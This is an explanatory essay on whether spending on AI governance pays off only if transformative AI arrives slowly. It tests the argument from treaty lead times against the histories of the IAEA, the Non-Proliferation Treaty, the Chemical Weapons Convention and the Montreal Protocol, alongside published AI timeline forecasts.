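# Treaty Lead Times and Whether AI Governance Work Pays Off Only if AI Arrives Slowly

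## What does the argument from treaty lead times claim?

AI governance is the work of making and enforcing rules for how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, technical standards, company policies and international agreements. Charitable donors fund some of this work, and they have to decide how much to spend now without knowing when transformative AI (AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution) will arrive. A donor might fund treaty research today, fund work that could produce results sooner, such as safety policy inside AI companies, or keep the money invested, perhaps in assets that gain value in scenarios where the cause most needs money (mission hedging).

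Treaties are slow, and some people infer that governance money is a poor bet unless AI is slow as well. Four cases supply the evidence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons. The Montreal Protocol phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments needed years or decades to negotiate and build each of them. In steps, the inference runs like this:

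1. Governance of transformative AI is effective only if it works through treaties and international institutions.
2. Such treaties and institutions take a decade or more to come into operation.
3. Governance work has no value if transformative AI arrives before they operate.
4. Therefore money spent on AI governance now pays off only in slow worlds, where transformative AI is more than a decade away.

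The conclusion follows if all three premises hold in this strong form. But if some useful governance needs no treaty, or some treaties take only two years, or half-finished work has some value, then governance funding can also pay off when AI arrives quickly.

The four steps are a reconstruction, since no author appears to have argued all the way from these four cases to a conclusion about money. People who write about AI treaties tend to cite these cases for another purpose. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Aaron Scher (2025) listed the NPT, the chemical weapons ban and the Montreal Protocol as precedents, and modelled his proposed inspection body on the IAEA. He argued that a treaty to halt the most advanced AI development should not be "a total non-starter", because states have done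 things like this before. Scher wants that treaty soon, and would presumably reject the conclusion above.

### Where the premises come from

Premise 1, the case for treaties, is the most familiar part of the argument. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that researchers prefer international agreements to domestic rules for several reasons. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance (verification) will probably require countries to cooperate. Harm from AI crosses borders, and states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety.

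These are good reasons to want a treaty, but they don't show that everything short of one is useless, and Scholefield and colleagues don't claim that it is. They propose a treaty that would put AI development above a set amount of computing power under strict oversight by a network of AI safety institutes, which several governments already have. They also favour starting at once with the measures that states can already carry out. Premise 1 depends on the stronger claim that nothing short of a treaty works. Testing it means looking at how quickly governments have agreed rules for AI so far, and at what governance work can achieve if AI arrives before a treaty.

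Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) made an earlier version of the claim about slowness (premise 2) in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, where they warned that technology may often outpace the founding of new international institutions. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. The paper's trade example shows that having more parties can slow negotiations. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs, while in the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree a 38% cut. Cihon, Maas and Kemp added that rules for a new technology are hard to agree when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when some parties know far more than others, and they thought both conditions fit AI closely.

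Those are only a handful of cases, and one of them took eight months. Cihon and colleagues also acknowledged that international law has sometimes responded quickly to new technology. They asked whether AI needs one central body or many smaller ones, and they counted slowness against the central body. A donor persuaded by them might fund smaller, quicker arrangements between like-minded states rather than fund nothing.

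Other writers take the same slowness as a reason to start early. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that work may need to begin years before the problem arrives, because new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate and even superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would not necessarily speed this up much. They also noted that early rules can last. They expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

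*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) claims that major change in the institutions of global order requires a crisis. If that is right, the wait for a treaty depends heavily on when a crisis opens a policy window, a limited period in which a previously impossible agreement becomes politically possible. The average lead time of past treaties would then be a weak guide to how long the next one will take.

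Premise 2 is the one that can best be checked against the historical record. Checking it means asking how long the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes took to build, how long the Montreal Protocol took and why it was quicker, whether these four cases are typical, and why governments reached some other agreements within months. Even a firm answer about past agreements would not settle how long a verified agreement on AI would take.

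The claim that late work is worthless (premise 3) gets the least defence, and people mostly assume it. The philosopher Toby Ord comes near it in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He wrote that plans that come to fruition after transformative AI arrives are likely to be "significantly disrupted". This is a weaker claim than saying the work is worthless, and it does not cover what an unfinished treaty effort leaves behind, such as draft texts, inspection methods and people who know the subject. This premise also depends on what governance work can achieve if AI arrives before a treaty.

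### The stages of a treaty

A lead time is the time from a stated starting point to a stated end point. Treaties have several possible starting and end points, so a lead time of "a decade or more" means little until someone specifies both.

A treaty starts as a proposal from a government or a private person, and the proposal obliges nobody to act. Formal talks open when governments send negotiators with a mandate. The talks succeed when the participants adopt a text, and adoption fixes the treaty's form and content. At a conference called to negotiate a treaty, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text unless they choose another rule, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*.

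Signature comes next. If a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not bind a state to the terms. It shows that the state is willing to continue, and the state must then refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state that has signed agrees to be bound by ratifying the treaty. This separate step gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws first. The treaty becomes binding on the states that have ratified it when it enters into force. Many treaties require a minimum number of ratifications for this, and some also require that certain states be among them or that a further waiting period pass.

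A treaty can take years to enter into force after its text is agreed. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies many of these rules, dates from 1969 but entered into force in January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties that involve international organisations, had still not entered into force when the United Nations issued its guide in 1999.

Two more stages matter for AI but are not in the legal glossary. The first is a working institution, which has staff, a budget and procedures, and carries out inspections or whatever else the treaty requires. Reaching this stage can take more negotiation. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed AI treaty, points out that the NPT did not settle the details of inspections, so later agreements with individual countries had to. The second is full compliance, when every party has done what it promised,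 such as destroying its last stockpile.

The choice of end points matters a lot. Suppose a chemist proposes a treaty against a dangerous solvent in 2000.

| Stage | Year | Years since first proposal | Years since talks opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 2000 | 0 | – |
| Formal talks open | 2006 | 6 | 0 |
| Adopted text | 2008 | 8 | 2 |
| Signature | 2008 | 8 | 2 |
| Last ratification needed | 2011 | 11 | 5 |
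| Entry into force | 2012 | 12 | 6 |
| Working institution | 2014 | 14 | 8 |
| Full compliance | 2025 | 25 | 19 |

The lead time is two years from the opening of talks to the adoption of the text, or 25 years from the first proposal to full compliance. Both figures are correct, so someone who wants treaties to look hopeless can choose the larger one.

For a donor, the relevant lead time runs from today until the treaty first changes what governments or companies do. People have been proposing AI treaties since at least 2023, so part of any lead time counted from first proposal has already passed. The treaty can also change behavior before it enters into force, because states may agree to apply it provisionally while ratification continues.

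States have other ways to make treaties faster. Some agreements bind on signature, without ratification, though governments mostly use these for routine business between two countries. States can also agree a framework convention, a general treaty that sets aims and procedures, and add specific obligations later in a protocol. The United Nations describes such protocols as a simpler and faster way to make treaties, and gives the Montreal Protocol as its example. Protocols also make lead times harder to measure, since the count could start with the framework or with the protocol.

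### Slow worlds, fast worlds and the 2030 cut-off

The other half of the argument concerns AI timelines, meaning the time from now until transformative AI arrives. A slow world is a possible future in which it arrives late, and a fast world is one in which it arrives soon. The boundary depends on how long the project takes. A world with twelve years left is slow for a treaty that takes ten years but fast for one that takes fifteen.

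An early version of the argument appears in *AGI Timelines in Governance* (December 2022). Siméon Campos and Amber Dawn Ace compared strategies for worlds in which artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) arrives before and after 2030, then about seven years away. They gave a 70% chance that, if AGI came before 2030, national government policy would have no strong positive effect. They set a high bar for "strong", such as forcing companies to isolate their most advanced models from outside networks during training. They reasoned that politicians act when voters care, and that a large enough shift in public opinion would probably take more than seven years.

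Campos and Ace also told readers who expected AGI before 2030 to beware of large-scale coordination efforts. They were 80% confident that this warning mattered more before 2030 than after, which does not directly measure how often such efforts fail. For the earlier period, they preferred work on how AI companies govern themselves. Their evidence was the general slowness of governments and large coalitions, and they cited no data on treaties. They did not reject coordination altogether, but advised anyone whose plan relied on it to start building the coalition immediately, so that they could begin carrying out the plan within the next few years.

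One commenter replied that it was close to indefensible to have "a timeline" rather than a probability distribution, given how uncertain everyone is. The commenter argued that moving the median by two years changes the probability of AGI by any particular date by only a few percentage points, so people with "different timelines" should mostly be making similar plans. Campos, who came nearest to making the argument from treaty lead times, half agreed. He said that an individual or a single organisation cannot practically plan for every date and does better to pick one. But he exempted large funders, who he thought should plan over the whole distribution, and he wanted them to hedge for long timelines even though his own were fairly short.

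Ord has since argued at length for expressing AI timelines as probability distributions. His threshold is AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. In early 2026 his median date for it was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. People with views like these assign some probability to AI arriving quickly and some to it arriving slowly.

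This changes what the conclusion means for a donor. Suppose a project is worth *V* if it finishes before transformative AI and nothing if it finishes after, which grants premise 3 in full. Its expected value is then

*V* × (probability that AI arrives after the project finishes).

Ord applied this to writing a book, which he estimated takes about five years to have an effect. He saw a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book kept 80% of its value. By the same calculation, if a treaty begun in 2026 takes ten years to come into operation, it keeps more than half its value under Ord's median of 2038. Kokotajlo's distribution puts 24% on dates after January 2037, so a treaty that began to work then would keep only about a quarter. The share would be lower for anyone who has shortened their timelines since early 2026.

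Spending on AI governance may be worthwhile even if it helps only when AI arrives slowly, because a one-in-four chance of a very large benefit can be worth more than the certainty of a small one.

The value of preparing for a scenario depends on both its probability and what Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls leverage, the difference that a given effort makes if the scenario occurs. The note compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It assumes no binding international agreements on transformative AI in the 2027 world, and predicts that strategies that take longer to produce results will be most valuable in the later worlds. It also predicts that later arrival would bring a slower takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it), giving institutions more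 time to react.

The argument from lead times doesn't settle whether a donor should pay now, because it doesn't compare starting a treaty effort now with starting one later. If AI is thirty years away, an effort that starts in five years might do just as well, in which case money spent today would achieve little even though AI arrived slowly. Spending now changes the outcome only in timelines where starting later would work less well.

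## How long did the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes take to build?

The IAEA took less than four years from first formal proposal to entry into force, the NPT more than eleven, and the Chemical Weapons Convention nearly twenty-nine. By this count, premise 2, that treaties take a decade or more to come into operation, holds for two of the three. But the figures depend on when the count begins, and they combine different kinds of delay. Diplomats spent some of these years drafting, but in many of the others, key governments either did not want an agreement or wanted one that their rivals could not accept. A treaty can also be in force for years before anyone checks that states obey it, so the dates of the first inspections matter too.

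### The IAEA: a failed start, then a quick success

Governments first tried to put nuclear energy under international control in 1946. In January, the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls and ways to eliminate nuclear weapons. In June, the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all nuclear activity that might threaten world security. It would also have the power to punish violators, and no great power could veto its decisions.

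The Baruch Plan put control before disarmament. Within days the Soviet Union proposed the reverse: states would ban nuclear weapons, destroy them within three months, and only then work out how to check on each other. David Fischer, who helped negotiate the IAEA's founding treaty and then worked at the agency for more than twenty years, writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) that the Soviet Union did offer a system of reporting and inspection in 1947. It resembled the one that states accepted twenty years later in the NPT, except that it would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States and its allies rejected it because they thought the controls were too weak. The UN Atomic Energy Commission held 200 sessions and gave up in 1949.

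Better diplomacy might not have saved Baruch's plan. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, and Fischer doubted that he would have accepted any American offer. So little of the seven and a half years between Baruch's plan and the next serious proposal was spent negotiating. By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, and American officials had concluded that nobody could now verify that the two superpowers held no secret stock of weapons or fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that bombs need). Complete abolition had become much harder to check than in 1946, and the next proposal was less ambitious.

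That proposal came after Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and Stalin died in March. On 8 December Eisenhower suggested to the General Assembly that the nuclear powers hand over some of their fissile material to a new agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful uses. He said a great merit of the idea was that work could begin without a complete system of worldwide inspection.

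The Soviet Union was dismissive at first, and the United States announced in May 1954 that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. Britain produced the first draft of the founding treaty, the Statute, that December. Early in 1955 a small group of Western and allied states, most of them uranium producers, began negotiating it in Washington. In July the Soviet Union agreed to join. An enlarged group of twelve states then settled nearly all of the final text in eight weeks, from February to April 1956.

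A conference of 82 states opened in New York in September. A rule requiring a two-thirds majority for any amendment protected the draft, and the conference approved the Statute on 23 October. Seventy states signed it three days later (Bechhoefer and Stein, *Atoms for Peace*, 1957). According to the official record accompanying the IAEA's *Statute*, it entered into force on 29 July 1957, three years and eight months after Eisenhower's speech.

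This was fast partly because the twelve did the drafting before the other seventy arrived, and partly because the Statute required little of its members. They had to pay their share of the IAEA's costs, but joining did not oblige them to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A state had to accept safeguards only if it received nuclear help through the IAEA or had agreed to them in some other arrangement.

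The resulting agency had a headquarters but very little to do. In a shorter article on the same history, Fischer wrote that the agency had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard" in 1957 and for several years afterwards. Commercial nuclear power was further off than Eisenhower had supposed, and nuclear material was plentiful, so few states needed the agency's supplies. The United States had its own inspection agreements with the countries it supplied. In 1958 it also agreed to let Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six West European states, inspect its own members.

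That agreement kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. It also removed the Soviet Union's main reason to support IAEA inspections, which was to see inside West Germany's nuclear industry. Moscow sided with India and other developing countries that saw inspections as a form of colonial control. In June 1958 India proposed, with Soviet backing, that the agency postpone setting up a safeguards division. The Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive body, rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6.

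Canada and Japan got past the deadlock with a deal in which Canada supplied uranium for a Japanese research reactor, which the two governments used to give the agency something to inspect. The Board approved special rules for that one reactor in January 1959, by 16 votes to 2. General rules took another two years, during which two committees redrafted them and the full membership held a heated debate. The Board adopted the first safeguards system on 31 January 1961, three and a half years after the Statute came into force.

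*The Agency's Safeguards* (IAEA, 1961) set out a modest system that covered only reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, which in practice meant research and experimental reactors. Inspectors normally had to give a week's notice and name the items they wanted to see. The host government could refuse particular inspectors, choose their route into the country and send officials to accompany them. The document also provided for a general review after two years in the light of experience. The IAEA carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway.

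### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: seven years without a draft

Ireland was the first country to formally propose what became the NPT, in a resolution it submitted to the General Assembly on 17 October 1958. In 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement. Neither superpower put forward a full draft until 1965.

Most of what changed in between happened outside the negotiations. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China did in 1964, which made it easier to imagine a world with dozens of nuclear states. The Cuban missile crisis took place between the two tests, in 1962. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) quotes a retired diplomat who had worked on the NPT and recalled that negotiations "began in earnest" after the crisis. Fischer also dated the superpowers' search for common ground to the aftermath of the crisis.

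The Soviet Union dropped its opposition to inspections in June 1963, when its representative surprised the Board of Governors by saying that Moscow had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. Fischer thought that better relations with Washington and the experience of helping China towards a bomb and then falling out with it had contributed, but he had no doubt that the underlying reason was worry about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. Five years earlier, the same worry had led the Soviet Union to obstruct the inspectors, because it did not expect them to be let into West Germany.

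The United States and the Soviet Union each produced a draft treaty in the late summer of 1965, but they did not submit identical drafts until August 1967. The main difficulty was again West Germany, which Moscow wanted to keep out of any nuclear force that NATO members might share. In 1966, Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to open all their nuclear facilities to the IAEA if West Germany would do the same. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970.

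The biggest change from the Soviet plan of 1947 was in who had to accept inspection. The NPT requires it only of states without nuclear weapons. The five countries that already had them kept them, and later volunteered some of their civilian plants for inspection. Once the superpowers had exempted themselves, they could agree quite easily on inspecting everyone else, which left disputes with the countries whose factories would be inspected.

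Those disputes began as soon as the treaty was in force. The NPT left the details of inspections to the safeguards agreement that each non-nuclear state had to conclude with the IAEA. States that had already ratified the treaty had to begin negotiating within 180 days of its entry into force and finish within eighteen months after that. An IAEA committee open to all members, 48 of which took part, wrote a model agreement in nine months, from June 1970 to March 1971. The new rules are called comprehensive safeguards because they applied to all the nuclear material in a country, not only to particular reactors or shipments.

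The committee could work this quickly because the IAEA's staff had already drafted a model, based on the agency's existing rules, and tried it out in a practice negotiation with Finland. Experts had also spent the late 1960s working out how to track nuclear material through a country's whole industry, for instance by dividing plants into zones and comparing what went in with what came out.

Even so, it took much longer to bring in some of the countries with the most advanced nuclear industries. Five Euratom members, including West Germany, refused to ratify the NPT until they knew what inspections they would face. They first proposed that Euratom do the inspecting and the IAEA only spot-check Euratom. The two organisations eventually agreed that both would inspect, and signed in April 1973. The five states ratified the NPT in May 1975, but some still had to pass domestic laws, and the safeguards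 agreement took effect only in February 1977. Japan feared getting worse terms than its European competitors and insisted on similar treatment. Its own agreement took effect in December 1977. NPT inspections began in these countries about seven years after the treaty came into force, and almost two decades after Ireland's proposal.

### Iraq and the gap in comprehensive safeguards

Under the 1971 system, inspectors checked the sites a government had declared but had no good way of finding sites it had kept secret.

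Baker collected several explanations from specialists for why negotiators left this gap, though he warned that the specialists mostly offered little evidence. Negotiators may have assumed that national intelligence services would find and report secret plants, or that few countries could build a complete set of secret facilities. Some governments considered unrestricted access for foreign inspectors politically unacceptable, and the IAEA had few methods for detecting a hidden plant. Most of these beliefs were reasonable in 1970 but became less true as the technology spread.

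Iraq exposed the gap in 1991. Its declared material was all accounted for, but after the Gulf War, inspectors with new powers from the UN Security Council found a separate programme to enrich uranium and design weapons, which had apparently begun in 1981. Fischer cited estimates that the programme involved many thousands of people and would have cost an industrialised country more than ten billion dollars. The head of the UN inspection commission estimated in 1991 that Iraq could have had enough material for a bomb within twelve to eighteen months, but weapon designers who studied the captured documents the next year thought a first crude weapon was at least three years away.

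The IAEA made some changes quickly and others slowly. Its officials started using powers they found they already had under existing agreements, such as taking environmental samples and asking for the designs of new plants earlier. The agreements had also always allowed special inspections of undeclared places, but the agency had never used that power before the Gulf War. Wider routine access required a new legal agreement, the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in 1997. It gives inspectors more information about a country's nuclear activities and access to many more places. It has spread slowly because each government has to agree to it separately. By 2023 over half of the non-nuclear members of the NPT had adopted it, but many had not.

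The NPT's verification worked in part before 1997. Baker found no known case of a state that acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the treaty, and none that tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. But these safeguards failed to reveal secret facilities that Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria built. The stronger system, under the Additional Protocol, has a clean but short record. Baker counted only one state, Iran, that seems to have pursued a weapons programme while applying an Additional Protocol, and inspectors did discover undeclared activity there. Either 1971 or 1997 is therefore a defensible date for the start of effective verification, and the choice changes the lead time by 26 years.

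### The Chemical Weapons Convention: a quarter of a century to a text

For two decades after the Second World War, governments worried mainly about nuclear war and gave chemical weapons little serious attention (MR Online, 2020). The superpowers included chemical weapons in the general disarmament plans they submitted in 1962, but nothing came of those plans. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), chemical weapons went onto the agenda of the disarmament conference in Geneva on 15 August 1968.

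Biological weapons were under discussion there at the same time, so the two can be compared unusually directly. States signed a convention against biological weapons in April 1972, less than four years later, but did not sign the one against chemical weapons until January 1993. One large difference between the two conventions is verification. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five international security agreements, points out that the biological convention has no formal process for inspections. The Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons in secret until defectors exposed the programme. Verification can't account for the whole twenty-year gap, because the superpowers also had tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons to give up. But leaving out inspections seems to have made the biological convention quicker to agree and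 weaker.

Progress on chemical weapons during the 1970s depended on the superpowers. At a summit in 1974 they agreed to work on a joint proposal for the Geneva conference, but talks from 1976 to 1980 did not produce one. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a guide to the negotiations from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists other draft conventions that governments submitted in the 1970s and treats verification as a separate subject at the start of the 1980s. The conference did not set up a working group on chemical weapons until 17 March 1980.

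Negotiations intensified after the United States proposed a complete draft convention in 1984. They sped up again towards the end of the decade, which the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* attributes to the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq War of 1980 to 1988. Relations between the superpowers then improved, and in February 1990 their foreign ministers agreed on a plan to speed up the talks, according to FAS's *CWC Timeline*. In June the two presidents signed a separate agreement to stop making chemical weapons once it entered into force, without waiting for the convention. Each country would also reduce its stocks to 5,000 tonnes by 2002 and let the other inspect their destruction. With the two largest owners of chemical weapons already committed to destroying most of them, the other negotiators had a much easier job,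 and the Geneva conference adopted the convention's text on 3 September 1992.

The convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993. ADST, an American organisation that collects diplomats' recollections, counts 130 signatures in the first two days. The convention entered into force four years and three months later, on 29 April 1997. It first needed 65 ratifications. In the meantime, a commission of the signatory states also had to settle questions the negotiators had left open and set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which would carry out inspections.

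Because of this preparation, the OPCW started inspecting within months of the convention's entry into force, whereas the IAEA had idle years after 1957. But the United States only finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023, 26 years after the convention took effect and 55 years after chemical weapons reached the agenda in Geneva.

### How the starting point changes the answer

The table gives the lead times in years. It dates the start of formal NPT talks to the drafts of 1965, since negotiators had no full text from either superpower before then. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, it uses 1968, when the subject was put on the agenda, as the date of the first proposal, and the American draft of 1984 as the first full draft, although less influential drafts appeared in the 1970s.

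| Regime | First proposal to entry into force | Formal talks to entry into force | First full draft to entry into force | Entry into force to effective verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 3.6 (Eisenhower, 1953) or 11.1 (Baruch, 1946) | about 2.5 (early 1955) | 2.6 (December 1954) | 3.5 (safeguards for small reactors, 1961) |
| NPT | 11.4 (Irish proposal, 1958) | 4.5 (1965) | 4.5 (1965) | 1 (model agreement, 1971), 7 (in force for Euratom states, 1977) or 27 (Additional Protocol, 1997) |
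| Chemical Weapons Convention | 28.7 (Geneva agenda, 1968) | 17.1 (working group, 1980) | 13 (US draft, 1984) | under 1 (OPCW inspections, 1997) |

The NPT entered into force four and a half years after the superpowers' drafts and more than eleven years after Ireland's proposal. Counting from that proposal to the comprehensive safeguards of 1971 gives more than twelve years. The figures for the IAEA vary about as much. In *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Goldschmidt, 1977), Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French official who took part in the negotiations, counts from the first idea of international control and so puts the Statute more than ten years later.

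Official accounts of how long the Chemical Weapons Convention took disagree in the same way, even when they use the same end point. UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, counts 12 years of negotiations before the text of September 1992, which fits a start in 1980. A former British official who had been involved, writing for Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 2022), counted about twenty years because he started with the biological convention of 1972. Counting from the American draft would give eight.

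None of these starting points is simply the right one. Counting from the first proposal exaggerates how long the work takes, because it includes long stretches when the governments that could have made a treaty weren't trying to. The work itself can be quick. Twelve states settled the IAEA's Statute in eight weeks, and 48 wrote the NPT's safeguards rules in nine months. But counting from the first full draft understates how long a treaty takes, because superpowers tend to write full drafts when they have already decided that they want a treaty, and the count leaves out the time they took to decide. A donor in 1958 who wanted to know when the Irish proposal would lead to a treaty could not have used the figure of four and a half years, since nobody knew then that the first full draft would come in 1965.

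The three regimes also aren't independent. The NPT could have inspections soon after 1970 because the IAEA had been building an inspectorate since 1958. If the NPT had needed a new agency, it would presumably have taken longer. Governments also modelled the OPCW on the IAEA. But a later treaty can borrow from all three regimes.

### Partial institutions and weaker verification came first

The nuclear record doesn't fit the premise, in the argument from lead times, that a treaty regime is worth nothing until it is complete. By the middle of 1964, the IAEA had safeguards agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors. By the middle of 1970, a few months after the NPT came into force and before the agency had any comprehensive agreements, it had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 68 research reactors, 10 power reactors and a few other plants. The agency extended its rules to large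 reactors in 1964, to plants that extract plutonium from used fuel in 1966, and to fuel factories in 1968. Its safeguards budget grew from $354,000 in 1965 to almost $1.3 million in 1970.

It is hard to tell how much these early inspections did to stop anyone from building a bomb. They applied only to particular plants and supplies, and a government could run other facilities without telling the IAEA. India, Israel and Pakistan all had some plants under this system and still developed nuclear weapons. But the system clearly gave the agency trained people and tested procedures, and it got governments used to foreign inspectors.

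Sometimes a partial institution proved valuable because of a provision that nobody expected to matter. At the 1956 conference on the IAEA's Statute, Thailand proposed a clause that would let any state ask the agency to apply safeguards to that state's nuclear activities. Fischer recalled that the more cynical delegations thought this naive, because no sensible government would inflict inspections on itself. The conference accepted the clause anyway, but its drafting committee thought such inspections so unlikely that it didn't provide a way to pay for them. The clause later became a legal basis for the IAEA's safeguards under the NPT. Eisenhower's central idea, a bank of fissile material that would reduce the superpowers' stocks, came to nothing.

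Baker found that the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control all followed weaker ones. IAEA safeguards grew from research reactors to all declared facilities and then, where states accepted the Additional Protocol, to undeclared ones. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and other remote monitoring in their first arms limitation agreements, in 1972, because Moscow thought inspectors would be spies. They accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and for long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher, in 1991.

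The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force, so by the usual measure its lead time has not ended, but an important part of its verification already works. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and eight had not when Baker wrote. Meanwhile, its preparatory organisation has been building a planned network of about 300 sensor stations, which detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

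This sequence has a few plausible explanations. Governments were reluctant to accept strict inspections until they had seen how milder ones worked. In the early 1960s they would have regarded an unannounced inspection as a violation of sovereignty, but the IAEA now uses such inspections routinely. Supporters of each new step could also cite a precedent, and inspectors had a chance to show that they could protect commercial and military secrets.

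This pattern comes from a small number of cases, and it doesn't prove that strong verification must begin weak. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial exception, since its members accepted inspections and a full-sized inspectorate from the start. But they could copy the IAEA, and they took much longer to agree on a text. Starting weak also left gaps in the nuclear system that governments did little to fix for twenty years, until the case of Iraq showed what the system could miss.

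Baker thought that the negotiators of the 1970s could have made inspections easier to improve later by building in more flexibility. When the IAEA needed to improve its inspections after 1991, it could introduce some changes, such as new equipment, by majority vote. Changes that needed ratification took years longer, and in many countries they never happened. He therefore recommended giving an early, incomplete system legal powers broad enough for officials to close its gaps quickly once governments want them closed. But a later majority could also use such powers to weaken the inspections, which worried the negotiators at the time.

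## How long did the Montreal Protocol take, and why was it quicker?

Governments opened formal talks on the Montreal Protocol in December 1986 and adopted its text nine and a half months later, on 16 September 1987. It entered into force on 1 January 1989. The IAEA's Statute, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention all took longer to negotiate. But the Protocol's negotiators started from a draft that had already been revised five times, and the first binding limit came fifteen years after the scientific warning of 1974 that led to the Protocol.

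### From a hypothesis to a framework convention

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic and don't burn, so companies used them in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, concluded that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them down and releases chlorine. Other researchers had suggested a year earlier that chlorine there would keep destroying ozone for decades. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer.

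Nobody had yet measured any such loss, and at first governments cooperated only on research. In March 1977, 32 countries adopted a World Plan of Action at a United Nations meeting in Washington. NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer* describes it as a 21-point research plan. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)387* (1977) noted that the meeting did not discuss controlling emissions.

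A few countries regulated CFCs on their own. The United States banned them in most spray cans in the late 1970s, and *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) credits that ban with levelling off world emissions until the early 1980s. The problem then looked less urgent. In 1980 the governing council of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) asked governments to cut their use of the two main CFCs, but the European Community, by then the largest producer, ignored the request.

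UNEP's council decided in May 1981 to begin work on a treaty, and experts from about 25 countries met in Stockholm in January 1982. Some thought the evidence already justified controls, while others wanted only more research. So they planned a framework convention to which governments could add protocols later. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1982), the group considered this flexibility necessary because the science was still developing.

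The group met seven times in three years, for about six weeks in all. Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed limits on CFCs in 1983, and by January 1985 there was a draft protocol as well as a draft convention. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) shows why the protocol got no further. The United States and the European Community each offered a limit that would require little change from it. The United States wanted a choice of measures that would credit countries for cuts they had already made, for instance in spray cans. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. The American expert objected that the cap was so far above current production that irreparable damage might occur before it had any effect.

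On 22 March 1985 the governments therefore adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer without any limits on CFCs. It committed them to cooperate on research and to take "appropriate measures", and it created a regular conference of the parties. But they also told UNEP, in a resolution printed with UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), to continue work on the protocol and call a conference to adopt it, "if possible in 1987".

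Governments spent much of the next year in joint studies and workshops on the science, the costs and the possible controls. When formal talks opened in December 1986, the United States proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%, and the European Community suggested limiting production of the two main CFCs, possibly at 1986 levels. The final compromise was a freeze at 1986 levels from July 1989, a 20% cut from July 1993 and a 50% cut from July 1998.

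The table gives the lead times in years from several possible starting points.

| Counting from | To adopted text (September 1987) | To entry into force (January 1989) | To first limit on CFCs (July 1989) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland's warning (1974) | 13 | 14.5 | 15 |
| UNEP's decision to start work on a treaty (May 1981) | 6.3 | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| First negotiating session (January 1982) | 5.7 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
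| First proposal to limit CFCs (1983) | about 4 | about 5.5 | about 6 |
| Opening of the final protocol talks (December 1986) | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

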